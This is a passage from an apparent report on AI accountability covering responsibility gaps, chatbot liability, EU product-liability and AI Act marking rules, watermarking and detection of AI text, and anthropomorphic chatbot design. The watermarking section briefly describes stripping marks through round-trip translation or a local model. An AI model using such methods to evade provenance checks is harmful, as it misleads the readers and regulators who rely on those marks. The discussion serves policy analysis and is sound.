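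Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a way to address all four. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In their version, control depends more on how well the whole system of people, machines and rules fits human reasons and abilities than on whether a person can press a button. This kind of control has two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. The machine itself need not understand those reasons, because the people working with it can. Some systems that run without supervision might meet this condition, such as a self-driving car in its own lane with signs it can read reliably.

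The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her to account for the system's behaviour, and must be able to fulfil that role.

Tracing is a stricter test than having a human in the loop. The invented benefits office would fail it because no one person had both the necessary knowledge and the authority. Its newer caseworkers could stop any letter but did not know what to look for, while the software company presumably knew the tool's weaknesses but did not see the claims.

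Tracking is harder to apply, because someone first has to decide whose reasons are relevant. A debt-collection system that responds perfectly to a minister's wish to save money may respond to none of the reasons a claimant would care about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest mapping everyone involved in designing, regulating and using a system, along with their aims, but this does not determine which aims should take priority. They present the approach as a sketch for later work to develop, so it is more useful for finding missing responsibilities than for certifying that a particular system is under control.

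### The critics

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists. As Danaher summarises the argument, either a harm can be traced to a person, who is then responsible for it, or nobody is a fitting target for blame and the demand to blame someone was mistaken.

The second half of this argument is less persuasive than the first. Suppose a hospital replaces a pathologist with a program. Before the change, a patient who received a wrong diagnosis could ask the pathologist what went wrong and expect an answer or an apology. If no one can give one now, the patient has lost something, even if it would be unfair to blame anybody. The hospital also chose to replace the pathologist, so it would be odd if doing so relieved it of the duty to answer.

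Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further than Tigard and argues that AI produces too many responsible people. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but he owes the parents an answer if they ask what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not stop in time.

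If an autonomous lorry hits someone, the same reasoning applies to the engineers, the testers, the staff who checked compliance with regulations, the designers of the warning display and perhaps the user. They all contributed and had some duty to guard against accidents. Kiener says his argument is not conclusive, and he accepts that having so many answerable people would be difficult to deal with in practice. Each person a victim asks for an explanation can easily refer them to somebody else. But on Kiener's view, a company cannot refuse to explain an outcome by using the common excuse that it was unexpected.

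*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* also gives a central role to demands for answers, as one way people locate responsibility. This suggests that, before any harm occurs, an organisation could name the person who will respond. A more recent paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The need for new terms is understandable, because failing to find out who is responsible is a very different problem from a mismatch between control and responsibility.

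Peter Königs, another sceptic, accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but doubts that they matter much. His view is most plausible for ordinary accidents. If insurance pays the injured and regulators keep dangerous products off the market, it may matter little that nobody deserves blame. One reply is that a person who decides badly can feel remorse or lose their job, so handing decisions to a machine, which has nothing at stake, removes one of the reasons for deciding carefully.

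Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can help with tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who need it. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make it themselves and live with the distress, or delegate it, which normally just moves the burden to another person. A machine does not suffer from making the choice, so delegating to one could spare everyone, provided that people accept that nobody will bear the usual responsibility for the result.

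The argument applies to fewer cases than its title might suggest, and Danaher says that it holds only sometimes. Averaging a claimant's wages was a mistake that a competent person could have corrected, and there was nothing tragic about it. Even with the ventilator, someone has to decide whether the program should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first, and Danaher recognises that the tragedy can reappear when people design the machine. An engineer who makes that decision months in advance, far from the ward, may find it less painful, but patients' families could still reasonably want to know who made it and why.

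### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system causes harm, the blame often falls on the human operator closest to it, even if they had little control over the failure. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this operator the "moral crumple zone". She was comparing them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and the organisations behind it.

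Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Those decisions made safety depend heavily on the operator's attention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the authorities also bear some moral culpability and owe the victim's family an explanation.

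Experiments give Elish's idea some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

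In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, however, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) found that participants given descriptions of bail decisions blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same job. Participants expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned the human more responsibility for present and future duties. The results may differ from those of the driving study because of the setting or how the researchers asked about blame.

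An operator can also be blamed for disagreeing with an AI system. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. A radiologist cannot know in advance when the system is right, so even if this seems fair in cases where it was, she may decide that it is safer to go along with the system, as some American doctors apparently do with NarxCare's opioid scores.

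All three experiments used invented cases and participants with nothing at stake. They show how people tend to judge at first, whereas a court would hear from witnesses and lawyers before reaching a verdict. Blaming "the AI" also does not settle who should pay damages or apologise, because an AI system cannot do either.

### A chatbot is not a separate defendant

Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer was that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. This contradicted another page on the site, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

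In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation.

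This was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. But the reasoning was ordinary and would also apply to a leaflet that printed the wrong price. Courts have taken a similar approach to professionals, as when a New York judge fined lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The tribunal did not need to decide whether a company that supplied the chatbot should share the cost. Nor did it find that a business is liable for every chatbot error regardless of care, since its decision rested on negligence.

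### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers companies further up the supply chain. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

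Liability under the Directive is strict. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The lift's maker therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings, which is almost the reverse of Matthias's conclusion.

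Proving a defect in complex software would be very difficult for most people. The Directive helps by letting a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

Claimants also benefit from presumptions, which a court accepts as true unless the defendant disproves them. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A broader presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is likely to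 have caused the damage.

One defence brings back a small part of the responsibility gap. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, not merely that its own engineers missed it. Member states may restrict this defence under certain conditions, so outcomes could vary by country. They have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and claimants will have to rely on the national version.

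The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. It would not cover a false debt demand like those in Robodebt if the victim lost only money. It also would not cover a rejected job application or an invented accusation that ruins someone's reputation.

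The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive (2022) was meant to help with some of those cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those against an organisation that had used an AI system carelessly. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

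Victims of discrimination, wrongful refusals and purely financial losses can still sue, but they must rely mainly on national law and whatever help with evidence it offers. Some have other routes, such as compensation under EU data-protection law. The withdrawn proposal would not have created a new right to damages where national law gave none, so its loss most affects people who have a good claim but cannot prove how the system reached its output.

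### Who pays for a missed warning?

Suppose a software developer sells an agent that reads tenants' repair requests, scores each one's urgency out of ten, and books a visit. A lettings company buys it. The developer's default is a same-day visit for any score of five or more, but the company raises the cutoff to seven to save on call-out charges. Each morning, an employee has an hour to approve 120 bookings, which leaves 30 seconds for each.

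A tenant writes that her boiler flame has turned yellow and that she gets headaches in the kitchen, both possible signs of carbon monoxide. The agent should have scored the message at nine or ten, but it gives it a six and books a visit for nine days later. The employee approves the booking. The tenant ends up in hospital, and the flat's owner loses two months' rent (€2,400).

The higher cutoff did harm only because the score was wrong, and the wrong score would still have led to a visit that day under the original cutoff. The employee could have rejected the booking regardless of the score or cutoff. The people responsible for the score, the people who raised the cutoff and the employee all contributed to the outcome, and each can blame the others.

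| Rule | Developer | Lettings company | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight and control, as Matthias understands them | Could foresee errors of this kind, but not this one | Chose the cutoff and the workload | Could stop the booking, but had little time or knowledge |
| Kiener's duty to answer | Owes an explanation | Owes an explanation | Owes an explanation |
| Negligence | Liable if its testing or warnings were inadequate | Liable if its cutoff or workload was careless, and usually for the employee's carelessness too | Liable in principle, though the employer usually pays |
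| Product Liability Directive | Liable for the injury if the agent was defective | Liable only if it substantially modified the agent | Not liable |

The tenant has a fairly strong case. She can claim against the developer under the Directive without proving carelessness, and her lost wages count because they result from the injury. The developer cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the lettings company's cutoff or the employee's approval, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the company later. If the agent runs on another company's language model and the fault is in that model, its maker may also be liable. Changing a cutoff that the developer offered as a setting probably would not count as a substantial modification.

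The flat's owner has a much weaker legal position. The Directive does not cover his loss because it is purely financial. He may have a claim under his contract with the lettings company, unless the contract excludes or limits it. He probably has no contract with the developer, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for lost income alone.

The AI Act would not compensate either of them directly. It sets duties for companies, and Nannini and colleagues note that these differ between the model provider, the agent's provider and the deployer, which may be three separate firms. The Act does not define "agent", and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The duties can still matter in court, because if a product breaches a mandatory safety rule, the court may presume it was defective.

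### Should developers answer for more as autonomy rises?

Interface proposes shifting liability towards developers as agents become more autonomous, and describes five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move to the developer and to the firms that integrate the agent into other products. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers and providers bear the greater share.

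The model for assigning responsibility is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. A 2018 act protects users from civil claims. Insurers compensate the victim promptly, without waiting for companies to settle whose software failed, and can then pursue the company that was best placed to prevent the crash.

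The main argument for the proposal is that people should not have to pay for what they could not control. The proposal would also counter a tendency Interface describes, in which firms at the end of the chain bear too much of the legal burden because they had little power to negotiate their contracts. It would also give developers a reason to build in activity logs, approval steps and emergency stops.

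Some evidence suggests that developers need such a reason. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. The developers knew that unclear accountability for an agent's actions was a risk, but they gave priority to fixing problems that threatened performance, user adoption, operational safety or clients' needs. They were also more reluctant to adopt safeguards that delayed the product or seemed to lie outside their responsibilities. Liability would make harm to outsiders a business problem too, though this is an inference, because the interviews covered only one company and did not test how its developers would respond to a change in the law.

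The comparison with cars has limits, which Interface partly acknowledges. A self-driving car has a narrow task, and it is usually clear whether the car or the person is driving. An agent may ask permission before it sends a payment but not before it deletes a file, so the same product can operate at several levels of autonomy. The user also chooses the agent's goal. If a user tells an agent to cut a company's costs "by any means" and it cancels the fire insurance, it is hard to see why the developer alone should be liable.

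A more serious difficulty is that an agent's formal level may not match the control anyone really has. In the repairs example, an employee approves every booking, so the agent looks like a closely supervised tool and liability would stay with the lettings company. A developer could keep its product at a low level by adding an "approve" button, and the employee would take the blame for errors she had little real control over. Interface wants the levels to reflect the control that users can realistically exercise. A court applying them would therefore need to know how long the employee had for each decision, what the screen showed her, and how often she had rejected a booking.

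## How can people tell who wrote something, and does it matter?

Everyone in the repairs example knew that software had proposed the visit, but readers of a document often cannot tell whether software had any part in it. Even if they could, they might not learn what they need to know, because "author" can mean whoever produced the words, whoever gets the credit or owns the copyright, or whoever vouches that the content is true. One person has often filled all three roles, although politicians have long put their names to speeches that somebody else wrote.

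### One report, several authors

Suppose a consultancy writes a 40-page report on a town's flood defences. An analyst uploads inspection records to an AI tool, which drafts 30 pages on the condition of the walls and pumps. She writes the ten pages of recommendations herself. A director, who is a civil engineer, approves the report, and the cover names the analyst and the director. The town council then publishes it.

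| Question | The 30 descriptive pages | The 10 pages of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the words? | The AI tool, from the analyst's records | The analyst |
| Who owns the copyright, under US rules? | Probably nobody, as far as the wording goes | The consultancy, as her employer |
| Who vouches for the content? | The director and the consultancy | The director and the consultancy |

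If the report lists a broken pump as working, the council needs an engineer who will answer for the mistake, and finding out that a machine wrote the sentence does not provide one. A rival firm that wants to reuse the description of the pumps needs to know its copyright status. An examiner assessing the analyst for a professional qualification needs to know which sentences are hers.

Who wrote a text can matter even when the text is accurate. A student's essay is supposed to show what the student can do, and a letter of apology is supposed to show that the sender thought about what happened. A chatbot could write either one perfectly and still defeat its purpose. Authorship matters less for a flood report, because most readers only need its description of the pumps to be accurate.

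In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, said that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Researchers may use such tools but must disclose it. The rule makes responsibility a condition of authorship, so a researcher who takes responsibility for a paragraph can be its author even if software drafted it.

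American copyright law depends on human creativity. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output of current AI tools to make the user its author. People can still hold copyright in text they write themselves, in creative arrangements of AI material, and in sufficiently creative changes to it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, also in 2025, a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who lost the case, had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the court did not decide how much a person has to contribute.

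Copyright is therefore weak evidence of who checked a document. If the director changes "working" to "broken" in the entry for one pump, that may be the most valuable edit in the report, but he gets no copyright for it because it is a factual correction. The analyst could get copyright in an elegant introduction even if it is full of mistakes.

### What writers claim and what readers notice

People who use AI to write may sign the result even when they do not think of it as theirs. Draxler and colleagues called this the "AI ghostwriter effect" in a 2024 paper of that name. In two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, people wrote short personal texts with the help of a language model. They tended not to feel that they owned the AI-generated text, yet they refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author. Their sense of ownership was stronger when they had more influence over the wording.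 Tailoring the text to their own style did not remove the effect.

Participants were readier to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed was human. This suggests that many people see AI as closer to a spellchecker, which nobody credits. The experiments were small and used an older model on low-stakes texts, so they do not show what an analyst would do with a report that could affect her career. But the same gap would be more serious in such a report. Someone who signs a text without feeling it is hers may also feel less need to check it, though the experiments did not test this.

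In *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025) compared the AI policies of European news organisations and universities. They conclude that social and legal norms for disclosing AI assistance, and for taking responsibility for the resulting text, are still unsettled. They had to check 27 universities to find ten with public guidelines.

If writers don't say whether they used AI, readers have to judge from the text itself, and most are bad at it. In 2023, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that people could not reliably distinguish human-written from AI-written self-descriptions of the kind used on dating and job sites. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a language model can easily produce all of these.

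People who often use AI for writing seem to be much better than others at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say which ones AI had written. Participants who rarely used AI tools did little better than guessing. But when five people who often used AI for writing voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or disguised. They looked for overused words and broader features such as formality and a lack of originality.

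The result is impressive, but few organisations could have five experienced readers check every document. The participants also read whole articles, which offer more clues than a job application or a short email. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test, and readers who had learned to recognise patterns in the old models' writing may need to learn new ones.

### The cost of being honest

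Writers have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments in which participants judged people, including professors, managers, analysts and designers, who had or had not disclosed using AI for a task. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who had. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove this loss of trust, but it was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought the AI system was accurate.

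Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy. People expect certain work to reflect human judgement, and admitting AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation. They also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it.

Together, these two findings suggest that whether concealment preserves more trust than disclosure depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing AI use would lower trust in the consultancy by 10 points and being exposed would lower it by 25. If the chance of exposure is 20%, concealment lowers trust by an average of 5 points, so the consultancy does better by keeping quiet. Disclosure becomes the better choice only once the chance of exposure rises above 40%. A duty to disclose is therefore weak unless somebody can detect a breach.

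Other research suggests that disclosure does not always change how people respond to a text. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-generated argument about a public policy. They told some participants an AI had written it, told others a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how far the message changed people's views or how accurate they thought it was.

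This does not contradict Schilke and Reimann, who asked about trust in the person using AI, since a reader may think less of a colleague for using a chatbot and still find the chatbot's argument convincing. But it weakens the hope that a label will make readers more careful with the content. In an experiment first released in 2023, Toff and Simon found that readers trusted news articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but that listing the sources used to produce the articles largely offset this loss of trust. Unlike a label alone, a list of sources gives readers something they can check.

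### Watermarks in the choice of words

Since neither writers nor readers are reliable, engineers have tried to build evidence of origin into the text itself. A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in 2023, and a simple version works like this:

1. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it gives every possible next token a probability.
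2. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two halves, one of them "green". The split looks random and changes at every step.
3. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, then picks the next token as usual.
4. To test a text, a detector with the same key reconstructs each split and counts the green tokens.

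In text written without the key, about half the tokens should be green by chance. The detector therefore measures how far the count exceeds half, compared with the usual random variation. If T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones, the score is:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

In a passage of 200 tokens, chance would make about 100 green, with a typical variation of about 7. If 130 are green, the score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.2. Far fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would score that high. A short text gives much weaker evidence. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the proportion is still 65%, but the score is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score that high.

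Editing weakens the pattern too. If rewriting leaves the bias in only half of the 200-token passage, the expected number of green tokens drops from 130 to 115. The score is then 2.1, which about one unmarked text in 50 would reach. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains how a student could remove the mark altogether by translating a text into English and back or running it through an open-source model on their own computer. A watermark is therefore most likely to catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer without changing it, including those who were not trying to hide anything.

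Some texts are hard to watermark. A model completing "The capital of France is" has only one sensible option, so the software cannot favour a green word without giving a wrong answer. Lists of facts and standard legal wording also leave little choice of words. Where the model has more choice, watermarking need not noticeably affect quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts have rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

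A positive result can also mislead. Someone could delete the word "not" from a watermarked safety notice, and the notice would still test as AI output even though a person had reversed its meaning. A negative result is even less informative, because the text may have come from a person, a model with a different key or a model with no watermark.

### Signed records attached to files

Images, video and audio can carry a record of their origin inside the file. The most common standard for this is C2PA, which a group of companies developed. When a program creates or edits a picture, it can record what it did, calculate a short digital fingerprint of the picture, and sign both with a cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record. If somebody alters the picture afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches.

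Forging such a signature is very difficult, but removing the record is easy. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some websites discard it when people upload pictures. The signature also proves only that the signer made a statement about the file. A camera company can confirm that one of its cameras took a photograph, but not that the scene in front of the camera was genuine.

Hidden watermarks in images can help when the signed record has been lost. According to Infostart, Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image's pixels that a detector can still find after cropping, compression or a screenshot. The two methods complement each other because the signed record holds more information but is easier to lose. Plain text is harder to trace, because copying a paragraph from a signed file into an email leaves the record behind. A watermark in the wording may then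 be the only evidence of where the text came from.

### Detectors and false accusations

AI-text detectors compare a passage with patterns learned from human and AI writing, then estimate which it resembles more. They do not need cooperation from the company that made the model. Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few people have used AI.

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of those written by AI and wrongly flags 2% of those written by students.

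| Essays written by AI | Correctly flagged | Students wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | about 20 | 52% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 300 | 270 | 14 | 5% |

The detector performs equally well in each row, but in the first row an accused student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of students' essays, it would make one false accusation in that row alongside the 18 correct ones.

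In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. One likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary, and detectors of that generation treated predictability as a sign of AI. A university therefore needs to know a detector's error rate for its own students, which may differ from the advertised one.

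Newer detectors seem to be much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several and found error rates close to zero for the best commercial one, even on short passages and text that other software had altered to seem more human. Kaffee and colleagues say that an organisation cannot currently detect undisclosed AI use. Given these results, that looks too pessimistic for long passages pasted in unchanged. It is still reasonable for mixed documents like the flood report, where the analyst may have rewritten half the sentences and a single score for the whole document would mean very little.

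A detector score is also hard for a student to dispute, because it doesn't give her a source to check, as an accusation of copying from a book would. She could show her notes and earlier drafts, if she kept them. A sensible university would treat the score as a reason to talk to her about the essay, since she can probably explain an argument she thought of herself.

### What European law now requires

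The amended Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark and that people can detect them as artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account.

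The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, had until 2 December 2026, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026). William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this extra period has ended. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to Article 50.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the marking duty to summaries and to rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning, but not to grammar corrections, translations or computer code. A provider must also make a means of detection available, because a mark that only the provider can read would not help anyone else. Until a common standard emerges, it may use its own detector if that detector works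 with those of other providers.

The guidelines allow a provider to rely on one marking technique if it meets all the requirements. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) doubts that any single technique will. Similarly, the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, generally calls for at least two layers of machine-readable marking for material other than text, and it recommends watermarks for all but the shortest AI texts, according to a law firm's summary in Dagens PS. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods meet the law.

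The European Commission says the marks concern how content was made and its artificial origin, not who created it. It adds that, for privacy reasons, providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A watermark in the flood report could show that a model drafted the page on pumps, but not whether the director had checked every line or had never opened the file.

### Does the editorial exemption reward real checking?

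Article 50(4) requires a deployer that publishes a deepfake (a realistic but artificial image, recording or video of existing people, places or events) to disclose that it is artificial. Deployers must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated. Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot is a separate duty.

Under an exemption to the rule for text, no label is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Accepting that responsibility in place of a label is reasonable if the reader mainly wants to know whether the pumps work. The exemption also spares a newspaper that checks its articles properly the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured.

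The Act itself does not define review, so a nominal signature might seem to be enough. The Commission's guidelines set a much higher standard:

- The reviewer must examine the substance of the text and have relevant knowledge of the subject. Checking the facts is the minimum.
- Spelling checks, automated reviews and quick approval without real engagement do not count. Nor does simply having an editorial policy.
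- If AI makes a substantive change after the final approval, the exemption no longer applies.
- The publisher should make public the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, in a place that is easy to find.

Several of the reports with invented sources would probably have failed this standard. The Commission treats a report for investors on a listed company's website as text that informs the public, but not a consultant's private advice to a client on complying with the law. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't apply to such advice, even though a false reference in it could do a lot of damage.

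Nobody has to label the flood report while it is only in the council's files. That may change once the council puts it online, because it then informs the public about safety. The consultancy used the AI tool, so it is probably the deployer. The Commission says that a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it cannot control whether the agency uses AI, and the council is in a similar position. But the council decides whether to publish the report and would normally be responsible for what is on its website. Unless the contract requires the consultancy to disclose its use of AI, the council may take responsibility for the report without knowing that AI drafted most of it.

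Incentives are a bigger problem than definitions. If the 30 AI-drafted pages contain 60 factual claims about walls and pumps, and checking each against the inspection records takes five minutes, a proper review would take five hours. Signing the approval form takes a minute. Either way, the published report looks the same, with the director's name on it and no AI label. A director who only skims the report would lose some trust by labeling it honestly, but can avoid that loss by claiming the exemption, unless somebody investigates.

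Fines can be large, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms). But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "human review" means. Enforcement also depends on national authorities having enough staff and a clear mandate. Dagens PS reports that the Swedish telecoms regulator's mandate to check AI marking ends on 31 December 2026. The regulator then becomes part of a new digital agency, whose instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act.

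Signatories to the code of practice promise to have suitable policies for human review before publication and to ensure that somebody holds editorial responsibility, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An inspector can verify a policy more easily than a review, because she can simply request a copy. To find out whether the director really checked the pumps, she would have to ask which claims he compared with which records, and whether he changed anything. If authorities accept a policy and a signature instead of asking such questions, the exemption will mostly reward putting a director's name on the cover rather than reviewing carefully.

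Even a nominal signature is better than none, because readers know whom to contact and the signatory has something to lose. But the exemption gives a careful publisher no reason to tell readers what it checked. Although the law doesn't require it, the consultancy could print a short note on the inside cover: "AI drafted chapters 1 to 6. An engineer compared every pump and wall entry with the March inspection records." Residents would learn more from that note than from the presence or absence of an AI label.

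## What happens when a system behaves like a person?

People who use a chatbot usually know that it is software, yet many still respond to it partly as they would to another person. The worry is that this anthropomorphism will lead them to trust the chatbot too much, check its answers less, tell it more about themselves and grow attached to it.

Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, distinguish anthropomorphism, which happens in the user's mind, from human-like design, which is a developer's choice. Either can occur without the other. For example, people see sad or happy faces in car headlights, and users may see a chatbot with a human name and a cartoon portrait as a gimmick.

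### What makes a chatbot seem human

Developers can make a system seem human in several ways. The examples here are invented.

| Cue | Example | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| First-person speech | "I think the second option is better." | Somebody has weighed the options |
| Claimed feelings or biography | "I was shy as a child too." | It has been through the same thing |
| Empathy and validation | "You're right to be angry." | Somebody understands and is on my side |
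| Voice, name and timing | A voice that laughs, or a pause before each reply | Somebody is there, thinking |
| Memory | "How did your sister's operation go?" | It cares about my family |

Some of these cues are more misleading than others. The sentence about shyness is false because a chatbot has never been a child. The question about the operation may rest on a real record of an earlier conversation, in which case only the inference that the chatbot cares is unsupported.

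When judging whether a chatbot seems human, users seem to pay most attention to how the conversation runs. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. All knew it was a chatbot, but 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. When asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and 22.5% mentioned its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

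When asked directly about consciousness in a questionnaire, however, 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. Some may have meant only that it responded sensibly. Survey figures on how many people believe AI is conscious therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask.

### How often chatbots use these cues

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an automated test for 14 human-like behaviours, including first-person pronouns, validation, and claims to have a body or feelings. It works like this:

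1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as one about favourite childhood activities, and adapted each to eight situations. This gave 960 openings across friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning.
2. A second language model played the user and kept each conversation going for five turns.
3. Three other models judged every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted if two of the three found it. The researchers simply counted the pronouns.

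Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all released in 2024, showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour in tests. First-person pronouns and validation were the only behaviours to appear in more than half of the messages from every model. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that stops after one reply would miss many of them.

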